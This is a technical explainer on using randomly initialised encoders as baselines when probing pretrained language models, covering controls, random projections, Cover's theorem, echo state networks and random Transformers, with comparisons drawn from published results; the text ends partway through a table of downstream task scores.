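# Untrained encoders as baselines for probing pretrained language models

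## What is an untrained encoder, and what is it meant to test?

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal vectors carry. A researcher holds the network's weights fixed and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from those vectors. In work on language, the property might be a word's part of speech, its tense or its place in the parse tree. The network is an encoder, which turns a sentence into vectors, either one for the whole sentence or one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Most of the encoders that researchers probe are pretrained, which means that they were trained on a large amount of text, usually to predict missing or upcoming words, before being applied to a particular task.

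An untrained encoder has the same architecture as the pretrained one, but some or all of its weights are random. Researchers probe both the same way and compare the scores. Probes often do well on random networks too, sometimes nearly as well as on pretrained ones, and a score that a probe can reach with random weights is not evidence of what training achieved.

### The probing procedure

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) illustrates part-of-speech tagging with the sentence "Soon she was running the office." The sentence comes from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus that includes *Wall Street Journal* text. The annotation marks *soon* as an adverb, *she* as a pronoun, *was* as a past-tense verb, *running* as an *-ing* verb form, *the* as a determiner and *office* as a singular noun. The full tag set has 45 tags.

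To probe an encoder for this property, the researcher feeds it the sentence and collects six vectors from one of its layers, one per word. Each vector is paired with its word's tag to make a training example, so the vector at *running* goes with the tag for *-ing* verbs. Most of the corpus's roughly 50,000 sentences supply such examples. The probe learns to map vectors to tags; in Zhang and Bowman's experiments, it is a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Training changes only the probe's weights, while the encoder stays frozen. Finally, the probe tags sentences from a part of the corpus not used in its training, and the share of correct tags is its held-out accuracy.

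The probe receives one vector at a time, so it can use context only if the vector already contains information about it. For example, *running* is a verb in "was running" but a noun in "the running of the office", and the probe must tag it without access to the neighbouring words.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes probing with two functions. The encoder *f* maps an input *x* to a vector *f*ₗ(*x*) at layer *l*, and the probe *g* maps that vector to a label *z*. The probe's score therefore depends on the encoder, the encoder's training data, the probe, and the labelled data used to train the probe. Using a fully untrained encoder removes the encoder's training data and keeps the architecture, the probe and the labelled data the same.

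### Embeddings, positions and contextual weights

The encoders in this literature begin with an embedding layer, which in most of them is a table with one vector for each vocabulary entry. An entry's vector is the same in every sentence, so *running* has the same vector in "was running" and "running water". The contextual weights come after the embedding layer and mix information between tokens, which the two main architectures do differently.

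An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the sentence one word at a time. At each step it updates a state vector by combining it with the embedding of the next word, so the state at *running* also contains some information about *soon she was*. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second network that reads the sentence backwards, and joins the two states. Word order doesn't have to be encoded separately, because the LSTM processes the words in order. ELMo, a widely used pretrained encoder from 2018, consists of two bidirectional LSTM layers on top of word vectors computed from each word's characters.

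A Transformer, the architecture behind BERT, has no such steps. Each layer updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of all tokens in the sentence. This mixture doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so the model adds to each token's embedding a vector that depends only on the token's position. In BERT, these position vectors are weights learned in training.

The embedding table can hold more parameters than the Transformer layers. *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) reports that multilingual BERT (mBERT), a version for 104 languages, has 86 million parameters in its twelve Transformer layers and 92 million in its embeddings. It therefore matters a great deal whether a researcher who "randomises BERT" also randomises the table.

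### From probe accuracy to learned knowledge

An untrained encoder is meant to test the inference that if a probe succeeds, pretraining taught the model the property. Belinkov writes that a good score is usually taken to mean that the model "has learned information relevant for the property". In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) support this reading by arguing that a probe adds few or no parameters of its own, so its success is "attributable to pretraining alone".

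The probe's success could also come from at least two other sources. One is the probe's own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the vectors preserve the input without loss, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task from them. The other is the input itself. A vector that only identifies the word *office* is already a good guide to its tag, and a network can pass on word identity without training. An untrained encoder keeps both of these sources but removes pretraining, so its score estimates how well a probe can do without it.

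Comparing a probe's accuracy with chance reveals little about its encoder. With 45 tags, a uniform random guess is right about 2% of the time. Always answering with the most common tag does better, but it still ignores the word. Zhang and Bowman used a stronger baseline, a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data, and it scored 89.9%. A probe that scored 90% would therefore beat random guessing by about 88 points but barely improve on the table. The best pretrained LSTM in their study reached 97.0%, and an untrained one reached a surprising 93.7%.

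*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a more drastic case. Linear probes for positive or negative sentiment in film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of pretrained BERT, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. The paper argues that a chance baseline does not separate the structure that the model computes from the structure already present in its input. The relevant measure is how much better probes do on the pretrained model than on the randomised one.

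That increment is the gain over the untrained encoder. If *A* stands for the probe's score, with the architecture, the probe and the data held constant,

gain = *A*(pretrained encoder) − *A*(untrained encoder).

Acs and colleagues tested probes on 247 tasks in 42 languages. Each task is to predict a grammatical feature of one word in a sentence, such as the tense of *read* in "I read your letter yesterday". Averaged over the tasks, always giving the most frequent answer scores 41.0%, a probe on mBERT with all its weights random scores 67.0%, and a probe on pretrained mBERT scores 90.4%. The pretrained model beats the majority guess by 49.4 points and the untrained encoder by 23.4, so more than half of its gain over the majority guess can be achieved without pretraining.

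*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) predicts that if pretraining has made a model represent meaning, probes should score higher on it than on a frozen random copy. A positive difference between the two scores fits that prediction, but its size is harder to interpret because the scores may depend on different information. Acs and colleagues concluded that probes on their random models relied mostly on word identity, so they declined to use random models as baselines in the rest of their study.

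An untrained encoder can score well above zero. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which probes for memorised text, a randomly initialised copy of the small language model Pythia-70M produced about three fifths of the pretrained model's average effect. The score also varies with the random initialisation. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, found that two random initialisations of the same network differed by 0.03 on average and by up to 0.115, on a scale from 0 to 1.

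### Four controls that share a name

Papers use "random baseline" for at least four different things. Each of them leaves different information within the probe's reach.

| Control | Same word, same starting vector | Traces of neighbouring words | Pretrained embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise unrelated to the input | no | no | no |
| One fixed random vector per word type | yes | no | no |
| Fully random encoder | yes | yes | no |
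| Random-layer encoder | yes | yes | yes |

Noise carries the least information about the text of the four. The researcher discards the encoder and draws a fresh random vector for every example, so two occurrences of *office* get unrelated vectors. The probe can learn only how frequent each label is. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, trained probes on such vectors for ten sentence-level tasks, including predicting sentence length and the tense of the main verb. Guessing scores 0.5 on the measure they used, and every result was within about 0.001 of that.

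One control gives each word type a fixed random vector, so every occurrence of *office* gets the same vector and the probe can memorise which label goes with it. Liu and colleagues include this control as a baseline, separate from random guessing, in their study of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The embedding layer of Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM also gives each word type a fixed random vector, and a probe on it scored 90.2%, close to the lookup table's 89.9%. A probe on these vectors has to give *running* the same tag wherever it occurs. It has no basis for tagging a word missing from the labelled data, because the vector of an unfamiliar noun is no closer to those of other nouns than to those of verbs.

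A fully random encoder passes random embeddings through random contextual weights. Zhang and Bowman drew theirs uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 and set the biases to zero. The resulting vector at *running* is a random function of *running* and the words around it. It differs after *was* and after *the*, and a probe with enough training examples can use that difference. Models that split words into pieces give the probe another source of information. The words that Acs and colleagues probed break into 3.1 pieces on average in mBERT, so words with the same ending can share a piece and its random vector. That shared vector may be all a probe needs to associate the ending with a grammatical feature.

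A random-layer encoder keeps the pretrained embeddings and randomises only the layers above them. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained bidirectional LSTM on ELMo's trained word layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) keeps the same layer and replaces all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. The probe can also use whatever pretraining stored in the word vectors, for instance that words with similar uses lie close together.

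The gain over a fully random encoder reflects the training of all the weights, while the gain over a random-layer encoder reflects the training of the contextual weights alone. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on the random-layer encoder and 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer. Both encoders contain a pretrained word layer, so the difference of 0.9 points leaves out what that layer contributes. For mBERT, the gain is 23.4 points over the fully random encoder and 16.9 over the random-layer encoder, which scores 73.5%. Pretrained embeddings under random layers account for the other 6.5 points. The same idea extends to finer divisions of the model, by component or by layer.

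### A noise control in practice

In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (April 2026), Bei, Chun and colleagues labelled the 5,088 tokens of the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or "others". They trained a linear probe on BERT's final-layer vectors for 70% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. For the control, they kept the labels and probe settings but replaced each token's vector with a separate 768-number vector of Gaussian noise, with the same standard deviation as the real vectors (0.5355). The probe reached 94% on BERT and 47% on noise. They take this to confirm that BERT encodes meaningful narrative information.

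The control rules out label frequencies, or some quirk of fitting a classifier in 768 dimensions, as the source of the probe's 94%, since the probe should then have done about as well on noise. But the 47% it scored on noise is an oddly low baseline. "Others" makes up 70.1% of the tokens, so always answering "others" would score 23 points higher. The class weights probably explain much of the low score. In training, an error on a causality token counted about 150 times as much as an error on "others", which pushed the probe away from answering "others".

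The larger problem is that noise removes word identity along with everything else. BERT gives similar vectors to different occurrences of *she*, but the noise vectors are unrelated even when the word is the same. Word identity should help considerably on this task. Pronouns make up 59.9% of the character tokens and proper nouns another 18.9%, and since the training and test tokens come from the same five chapters, the same names and pronouns appear in both. The 25 causality tokens comprise only seven word types, and eleven of them are *for*. Bei and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling scheme ties the categories to parts of speech, and they leave a baseline that uses only parts of speech to future work.

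They cite Hewitt and Liang for the idea of a control, but Hewitt and Liang's own control changes the labels rather than the encoder. It keeps the pretrained model's vectors and gives each word type a random label, to measure how much a probe can achieve by recognising words.

Some of the evidence suggests that the probe used more than word identity. The annotation marks *for* as causality in some sentences and as "others" in the rest. A probe given one fixed vector per word could not separate the two uses, yet this probe found six of the eight causality tokens in the test set. But eight tokens are very few, and even a fully random BERT would let neighbouring words affect the vector at *for*. Bei and colleagues did not probe an untrained BERT, so the 47-point difference combines whatever BERT learned in pretraining with whatever information a random network would have preserved from the input.

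## Why can anything be read from a network with random weights?

An untrained encoder is random only in how its weights are chosen. The researcher draws them once and freezes them, so a given sentence produces the same vectors every time. How well a probe does depends on how much information about the sentence those vectors keep, and on whether a small classifier can use it.

### Random projections

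The simplest random layer multiplies each vector by a matrix of random numbers, which makes every output coordinate a random weighted sum of the input coordinates. One such sum reveals little about the input, but several hundred together preserve its geometry. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result from 1984, puts a figure on this. In words, *n* points can move into a space whose dimension grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and every distance between two of them will stay nearly the same. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, give it in symbols. For any set *X* of *n* points in *d*-dimensional space and any ε between 0 and 1/2, there is a map *f* into *m* dimensions, with *m* at most a constant times ε⁻² log *n*, such that for all *x* and *y* in *X*

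(1 − ε)‖*x* − *y*‖² ≤ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖*x* − *y*‖².

The standard proof uses a random matrix for *f*. For any pair of points, the squared length of their projected difference is a sum of *m* random terms whose expected value is the original squared distance. The chance that the sum differs from this value by more than a proportion ε shrinks exponentially as *m* grows. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so once the chance of failure for each pair is below 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)), some matrix must work for all pairs at once. With a slightly larger *m*, any given draw is likely to work. The matrix can be chosen without looking at the points, just as an untrained encoder's weights are set without looking at its inputs.

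Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, start from a version in which 24 ln *n* / (3ε² − 2ε³) dimensions are enough, and lower that number by 13% to 30%. For 10,000 vectors and 768 dimensions, the width of the standard BERT model, the original formula guarantees that every distance is preserved to within about 35%, a worst case over some 50 million pairs. For a single pair under a Gaussian random matrix, the squared distance has a standard deviation of only √(2/768), or about 5%. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that log(2 + ε²*n*) can replace log *n*, which settles how few dimensions suffice. But Jain's map is built for the particular points, so the improvement doesn't carry over to random weights drawn without reference to the data.

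A linear probe depends on distances because it computes inner products, and the inner product of two vectors depends only on their lengths and the distance between them. Larsen and Nelson use this to show that a map satisfying the lemma changes the inner products in their construction by at most 4ε. The same bound holds for any unit vectors in *X* if *X* also includes the origin. Suppose a linear probe with unit weight vector *w* separates nouns from verbs by the sign of *w*·*x*, and every *w*·*x* is more than 4ε from zero. If *X* also includes *w*, the projected *w* separates the projected nouns from the projected verbs.

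A random projection roughly preserves the distances between embeddings, so if pretrained embeddings place nouns near other nouns, the nouns stay close together. Random embeddings start out about equally far apart and remain so after the projection.

A random layer can also widen its input. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) multiplies 300-dimensional word embeddings by a random matrix to get 4,096 dimensions. This linear map almost surely loses no information, since solving a set of linear equations recovers the original vector exactly. It also makes nothing newly linearly separable, because a linear probe *u* on the widened vector *Wx* computes *u*·(*Wx*) = (*W*ᵀ*u*)·*x*, which a linear probe on the original vector *x* could also compute. Any gain in separability has to come from a nonlinear step, such as taking the maximum over the words in a sentence.

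### Cover's theorem

Wieting and Kiela appeal to a result by the information theorist Thomas Cover for why nonlinear expansion helps. The function-counting theorem concerns *N* points in *d* dimensions and the 2^*N* ways of assigning them to two classes. The points must be in general position, which means that any *d* of them are linearly independent. The number of assignments that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is then

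*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 × Σ (*N* − 1 choose *k*), summed over *k* from 0 to *d* − 1.

The proof in Orhan (2014), *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the first *N* points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because tilting that hyperplane slightly puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point reduces the dimension by one, so *C*(*N*, *d* − 1) labellings extend in both ways. Hence *C*(*N* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d* − 1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

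With four points there are 16 labellings, and the binomial coefficients (3 choose *k*) are 1, 3, 3 and 1.

| Dimensions | Calculation | Separable labellings out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × (1 + 3) | 8 |
| 3 | 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) | 14 |
| 4 | 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) | 16 |

Subject–verb agreement shows which two labellings a linear probe cannot learn in three dimensions. A clause can be represented by a constant 1, a second number that is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and a third that does the same for the verb. "The dog bites" is then (1, 0, 0) and "the dogs bite" is (1, 1, 1), while the ungrammatical "the dog bite" and "the dogs bites" are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Both pairs add up to (2, 1, 1), so no weighted sum of the coordinates can be positive for both grammatical clauses and negative for both ungrammatical ones, or the reverse. A linear probe therefore cannot learn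 agreement from these coordinates, though it can learn the other 14 labellings of the four clauses.

A fourth coordinate equal to the product of the two plural markers makes all 16 possible. So does almost any unit that takes a random weighted sum of the three coordinates and replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU), provided that the sum is positive for some of the clauses and negative for others. A random network with hundreds of nonlinear units supplies many coordinates of this kind. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) includes such cases by applying the count to the output of any fixed set of measurements, linear or not.

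Cover's theorem counts the two-way labellings of *N* points in *d* dimensions that a hyperplane can separate. Exactly half of all labellings are separable at *N* = 2*d*. When *d* is large, the share is close to 1 for *N* below 2*d* and close to 0 for *N* above it. A linear probe on 768-dimensional vectors could thus fit most arbitrary labellings of up to about 1,500 tokens, if their vectors are in general position. Zhang and Bowman's corpus is far larger, so this capacity can't explain the high tagging accuracy of probes on their untrained LSTM.

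Fitting the training data also does not settle the label of a new token. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes can both fit the training data but put the point in different classes. The induction step in the proof shows that a new point is ambiguous for *C*(*N*, *d* − 1) of the *C*(*N*, *d*) separable labellings. With four training points in three dimensions, that is 8 out of 14. In high dimensions, with β training points per dimension and β above 2, the share approaches 1/(β − 1), so even with eleven points per dimension, a new point is ambiguous for about a tenth of the separable labellings.

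These figures assume random labels. Cover sets aside "bunching according to category", but nouns and verbs do bunch, in that the same word usually takes the same part-of-speech tag. A probe can use this on new sentences if similar inputs still have similar vectors after the random nonlinear layer.

Random weights can preserve information about how close inputs are to each other. The random features of Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, which Wieting and Kiela cite as a seminal use of random weights, are an example. One version computes √2 cos(*ω*·*x* + *b*), with Gaussian weights *ω* and a random shift *b* between 0 and 2π. Over many such features, the average product of the values for *x* and *y* approaches exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A linear probe on the features can therefore draw curved boundaries in the original space while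 still giving nearby inputs similar scores.

A random network can also preserve a property in a form that a linear probe can't use. In *How Powerful Are Randomly Initialized Pointcloud Set Functions?*, Sanghi and Jayaraman (2020) froze an untrained PointNet, a network that processes three-dimensional shapes as sets of points, and trained classifiers on its output. When the network had normalisation layers, which keep the scale of its internal vectors steady, a linear classifier reached between 83% and 86% accuracy on 40 kinds of object, against 89.2% for a fully trained PointNet. Without these layers, the linear classifier fell to 19.9%, but a three-layer classifier reached 86.3%, so the output still contained the shape information. The three-layer classifier had its own normalisation, so part of its advantage may come from rescaling the vectors rather than from drawing curved boundaries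 between classes.

### Random recurrence

A sentence encoder also has to combine words, and a recurrent network does so by carrying a state forward. Reservoir computing, a method from the early 2000s, keeps the recurrent weights random and trains only a linear readout, which makes it very close to probing an untrained LSTM. Its best-known form is the echo state network. In Wieting and Kiela's notation, with *e*ᵢ the embedding of word *i* and *h*ᵢ the state after it, the update is

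*h̃*ᵢ = *f*(*W*ᵉ*e*ᵢ + *W*ʰ*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*)

*h*ᵢ = (1 − α)*h*ᵢ₋₁ + α*h̃*ᵢ.

(They write *W*ⁱ for the input matrix, which is *W*ᵉ here.) The matrices and the bias *b* are random and fixed, and *f* is usually tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The leak rate α is greater than 0 and at most 1. When α is 1, the new state replaces the old one entirely. At lower values, the old state persists for longer.

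A toy example shows how word order affects the state. Let the state be a single number that starts at 0, with α = 1, a recurrent weight of 0.5 and no squashing function, so that *h*ᵢ = 0.5*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *e*ᵢ. Let *dog* = 1, *bites* = 2 and *man* = 3.

| Sentence | After word 1 | After word 2 | After word 3 | Sum of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | 1 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 6 |
| man bites dog | 3 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 6 |

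The sums are equal, but the final states differ because each word's weight halves at every step. The final state therefore depends on word order, even though nobody trained the network to represent it.

One number isn't enough to identify a sentence, though, because "man dog man" also ends at 4.25. A second unit with a recurrent weight of 0.9 would separate the two, ending at 5.61 for "dog bites man" and 6.33 for "man dog man". Three units with different weights would let a linear probe recover all three words exactly. Wide random networks have hundreds of units, so they can hold many recent words at once. But in a unit with weight 0.5, a word from ten steps back contributes less than a thousandth of its original value.

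This fading is useful because it stops the state from depending on how the network started. If the toy network starts at 8 instead of 0, the difference is 4 after one word, 2 after two and 1 after three. *Echo State and Band-pass Networks with aqueous memristors* (2025) defines a network as having the echo state property if any two starting states, given the same inputs, converge at a rate that doesn't depend on the inputs or the starting states. After enough words, the state is a function of the recent words alone, so a probe can read it.

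The usual way to get this property is to scale *W*ʰ until its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. In the toy network it is 0.5. *Reservoir Computing* (2025) describes the spectral radius as a crude measure of memory, which gets longer as the radius increases, until the network amplifies old inputs instead of forgetting them. A more direct test is whether a readout can recover the input from *k* steps earlier. Zhang and Bowman ran a similar test on untrained LSTMs by probing for the identity of neighbouring words.

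The recipe usually works, but it isn't guaranteed to. *Empirical Analysis of the Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of the Echo State* (2017) links the conditions that guarantee the property to singular values, which measure how far a matrix can stretch a vector in one step. If the largest singular value of *W*ʰ is below 1, then with tanh and α = 1 every step shrinks the difference between two states, because tanh never increases a difference. Eigenvalues describe only long-run growth. For example, a two-by-two matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 10 off the diagonal has spectral radius 0 but stretches some vectors tenfold.

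*The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) reports that a network can still forget its starting state when its spectral radius is above 1. Strong inputs push tanh into its flat regions, where differences between states shrink, so whether a network forgets its starting state can depend on its inputs.

Wieting and Kiela note that it is unclear whether random LSTMs have the echo state property. The LSTM's design suggests that some come close. An LSTM multiplies its memory at each step by a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that is 0.5 when the gate's input is zero. Zhang and Bowman's small weights and zero biases should keep the gates near 0.5, so their untrained LSTM probably fades old words at about the same rate as the toy network. The nearest words then have the most influence, which tagging requires. Wieting and Kiela used random LSTMs and echo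 state networks to build whole-sentence vectors, and the results were not far below those of trained encoders.

### Random Transformers

A Transformer's residual path adds each layer's output to its input instead of replacing it, so a token's own embedding is carried through every layer. Context comes from attention rather than from a running state. For each token, attention computes a score for every other token by comparing a "query" vector with a "key" vector, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the tokens' "value" vectors. When the network's weights are small and random, all the scores are close to zero, so the attention weights are nearly equal. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared random attention with a plain average and found that token similarity evolved almost identically over 12 layers.

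If attention is exactly uniform, a layer turns the vector *x*ₜ of token *t* into

*x*ₜ′ = α*x*ₜ + *W*ᵥ*x̄*,

where *x̄* is the average over the sentence, *W*ᵥ is the random value matrix, and α is now the strength of the residual path, which is 1 in a standard BERT. The second term is the same for every token. Subtracting two tokens removes it, leaving *x*ₜ′ − *x*ₛ′ = α(*x*ₜ − *x*ₛ). Random attention therefore does nothing to the differences between the words of a sentence, and every token also receives a faint summary of the words around it. The summary is faint because averaging unrelated vectors makes them cancel: over 25 tokens, the average is about a fifth as long as a single vector.

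Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, worked out when attention is uniform. They define β as the standard deviation of the attention scores divided by √(log *T*), where *T* is the number of tokens in the sentence. In the limit of long sentences, attention stays spread out if β is below a critical value, which is √2 in the first layer. Their BERT-style model had a β of about 0.02 under the standard initialisation of the widely used Hugging Face library. At that value, a typical attention weight in a 100-token sentence differs from the uniform weight by about 4%.

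Above the critical value of β, attention concentrates on a few tokens, and which ones depends on the random weights. At β = 1.8, their formula implies that each token effectively attends to about five others. This dilutes the context less, but the selection of those tokens is unrelated to language.

In a model like BERT, position vectors immediately affect each word's own vector. *Dog* starts as *dog* plus position 1 in "dog bites man" and as *dog* plus position 3 in "man bites dog". Word order takes longer to affect the vectors of neighbouring words. If attention is uniform, the first layer averages the same three words and the same three positions in both sentences, and *bites* is second in both, so *bites* has the same vector after the first attention step. A later average can reflect which word was where only after a nonlinear step has acted on each word together with its position. Slightly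 uneven attention, and normalisation before it, let a little of this information through earlier. A random LSTM, by contrast, puts the preceding word into its state immediately and gives it more weight than distant words.

Causal Transformers such as GPT-2, in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, encode some word order even without position vectors. With the toy values, the running averages are 1, 1.5 and 2 for "dog bites man" and 3, 2.5 and 2 for "man bites dog", so the vector at *bites* differs between the two sentences, although the last vector is the same. Position also affects the size of the attention output. The output at the *i*-th token is an average of *i* vectors, so its variance falls as 1/*i*. Li and colleagues found almost exactly this decline over 32 positions in a random attention block.

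Every layer adds something that the tokens have in common, and after enough layers the common part can outweigh the rest. Signal-propagation theory measures this by the average cosine similarity between token vectors, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 when all of them point the same way. Researchers call the approach to 1 rank collapse. Much of the shared part comes from the feed-forward network in each layer, rather than from the attention that precedes it. Li and colleagues prove that a random layer with ReLU, whose outputs are never negative, gives two unrelated inputs an expected similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32, and that more such layers drive it towards 1. With tanh, which is symmetric around zero, the expected similarity stays at 0.

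Averaging then makes whatever is shared more prominent, because the individual parts cancel. In a simplified model with no residual path, one ReLU block raised the similarity between different random sequences to 0.31. Adding a second block raised it to 0.49, while averaging over 128 tokens instead raised it to 0.98. In a more realistic 12-layer model with residual paths, Li and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.46 with both components, 0.25 without attention, and almost exactly 0 with attention alone.

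The residual path slows the collapse but doesn't stop it. Giorlandino and Goldt give a rule for how the similarity between tokens changes from one layer to the next. Iterating it for BERT's layout, with the weight variances from their experiments and a residual strength of 1, gives an average similarity of about 0.2 after 12 layers and more than 0.99 after 60. Their training runs are consistent with this: a 60-layer model failed to learn with a residual strength of 1 but learned with strengths of 1.5 and 2. A standard 12-layer BERT with random weights is therefore shallow enough to keep its tokens well apart.

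The placement of normalisation also matters. BERT normalises after adding the residual. Giorlandino and Goldt predict that normalising before each block would postpone the collapse considerably, and that subtracting the average value vector from the attention output would prevent it. *Transforming Rank* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring effective rank, roughly the number of directions a set of vectors uses, in very deep random networks. With normalisation before each block, the rank collapsed whichever normaliser was used. Only normalising the block's output with its mean subtracted prevented this.

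Token vectors can be very similar and still carry information that a probe can read. If every token vector consists of a large shared part and a small part of its own, a probe can learn to ignore the shared part. Its success depends on how large the small part is relative to rounding errors, any penalty on large probe weights, and how long the probe trains. Sanghi and Jayaraman's untrained networks illustrate the practical effect. A linear classifier's accuracy on the 40 kinds of object fell from 72.2% with one layer to 15.1% with five when the networks had no normalisation, but rose from 75.4% to 86.4% when they did.

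## How close do random sentence encoders come to trained ones?

A sentence encoder represents a sentence of any length as one vector. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduces ten probing tasks to test what these vectors retain, and includes encoders with random weights in the comparison. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences from a corpus of books.

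Conneau and colleagues trained each of three architectures on seven tasks, including translation, and also probed each one untrained, as a random-layer encoder. All three used frozen fastText embeddings, which are pretrained vectors of 300 numbers per word. Two were bidirectional LSTMs that differed only in how they reduced a sentence to one vector. One kept the last state, while the other used max pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate over all positions in the sentence. The third was an eight-layer convolutional network, which combines each word with its neighbours in small windows.

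The table gives probe accuracy for a plain average of the fastText embeddings, the max-pooling LSTM with random weights, and the same LSTM after training on English–French translation.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Majority guess | Averaged embeddings | Untrained LSTM | Translation LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | which of six length ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Word content | which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
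| Tree depth | depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Top constituents | the phrases directly below the sentence node | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Bigram shift | whether two adjacent words have been swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Tense | tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject number | singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Object number | singular or plural object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
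| Odd man out | whether a noun or verb has been replaced | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Coordination inversion | whether two joined clauses have been swapped | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

Over the ten tasks, the untrained LSTM averages 74.9% and the trained one 76.3%. The gap is this narrow only because training on translation lowered the word content score by 30 points. On the other nine tasks, the trained LSTM is ahead by 4.9 points on average.

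A probe can do well on the tense task without finding the main verb, because the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2% of test sentences. The same kind of match holds in 75.9% of test sentences for subject number and 78.7% for object number. Pretrained embeddings already encode tense and number, and their average indicates the majority value, so an LSTM, trained or not, can add little on the tense task.

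Architecture made a large difference among the untrained encoders. The LSTM that keeps only its last state scored 43.8% on word content, less than half the score of the LSTM with max pooling, as one would expect if a random recurrent state gradually loses information about earlier words. The convolutional network scored 17.1% on word content but 90.3% on sentence length.

### Three encoders with no trained weights

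Following up on these results, Wieting and Kiela asked how well an untrained sentence encoder could do on standard benchmarks. Each of their three encoders turns the pretrained embeddings *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ of a sentence's *n* words into a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers.

The simplest is the bag of random embedding projections, or BOREP. It multiplies every word's embedding by the same random matrix *W* and then pools over the words, by taking either the maximum or the mean of each coordinate:

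*h* = pool(*We*₁, *We*₂, …, *We*ₙ).

The matrix has 4,096 rows and *d* = 300 columns, with entries drawn uniformly between −1/√*d* and 1/√*d*. Reordering the words only reorders the list inside the brackets, so *h* doesn't depend on word order.

The random LSTM replaces the separate projections with a bidirectional LSTM:

*h* = pool(BiLSTM(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)).

It has 2,048 random units in each direction. The echo state network has the same overall form,

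*h* = pool(ESN(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)),

but uses the simpler recurrent update with a leak rate, again in both directions. Wieting and Kiela never trained its matrices, but they did search over settings such as the spectral radius and report the best configuration.

Only the classifier on top is trained, and it is a logistic regression, which amounts to a linear probe. Wieting and Kiela ran each experiment with five seeds, drawing new random weights each time, and averaged the scores.

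### Ten downstream tasks

They compared these encoders with two prominent trained ones, InferSent and SkipThought. InferSent is a max-pooling LSTM with 4,096 dimensions. Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*. They kept its word embeddings fixed, so only the contextual weights and the classifier learned from the roughly one million sentence pairs. SkipThought learned from 64 million sentences by predicting the sentences around each one, and its best version took a month to train.

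The comparison covers ten downstream tasks, such as classifying reviews or detecting paraphrases. On average, the best random encoder scores 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 above SkipThought. However, SkipThought used older word embeddings, so the 0.4-point gap partly reflects progress in embeddings and doesn't isolate the effect of SkipThought's training.

The next table compares Wieting and Kiela's scores on eight of the tasks with those Conneau and colleagues list for the trained encoders.

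| Task | Averaged embeddings (300) | BOREP | Random LSTM | Echo state network | SkipThought | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | 77.3 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 79.4 | 81.1 |
| Product reviews (CR) | 78.6 | 79.5 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 83.1 | 86.3 |
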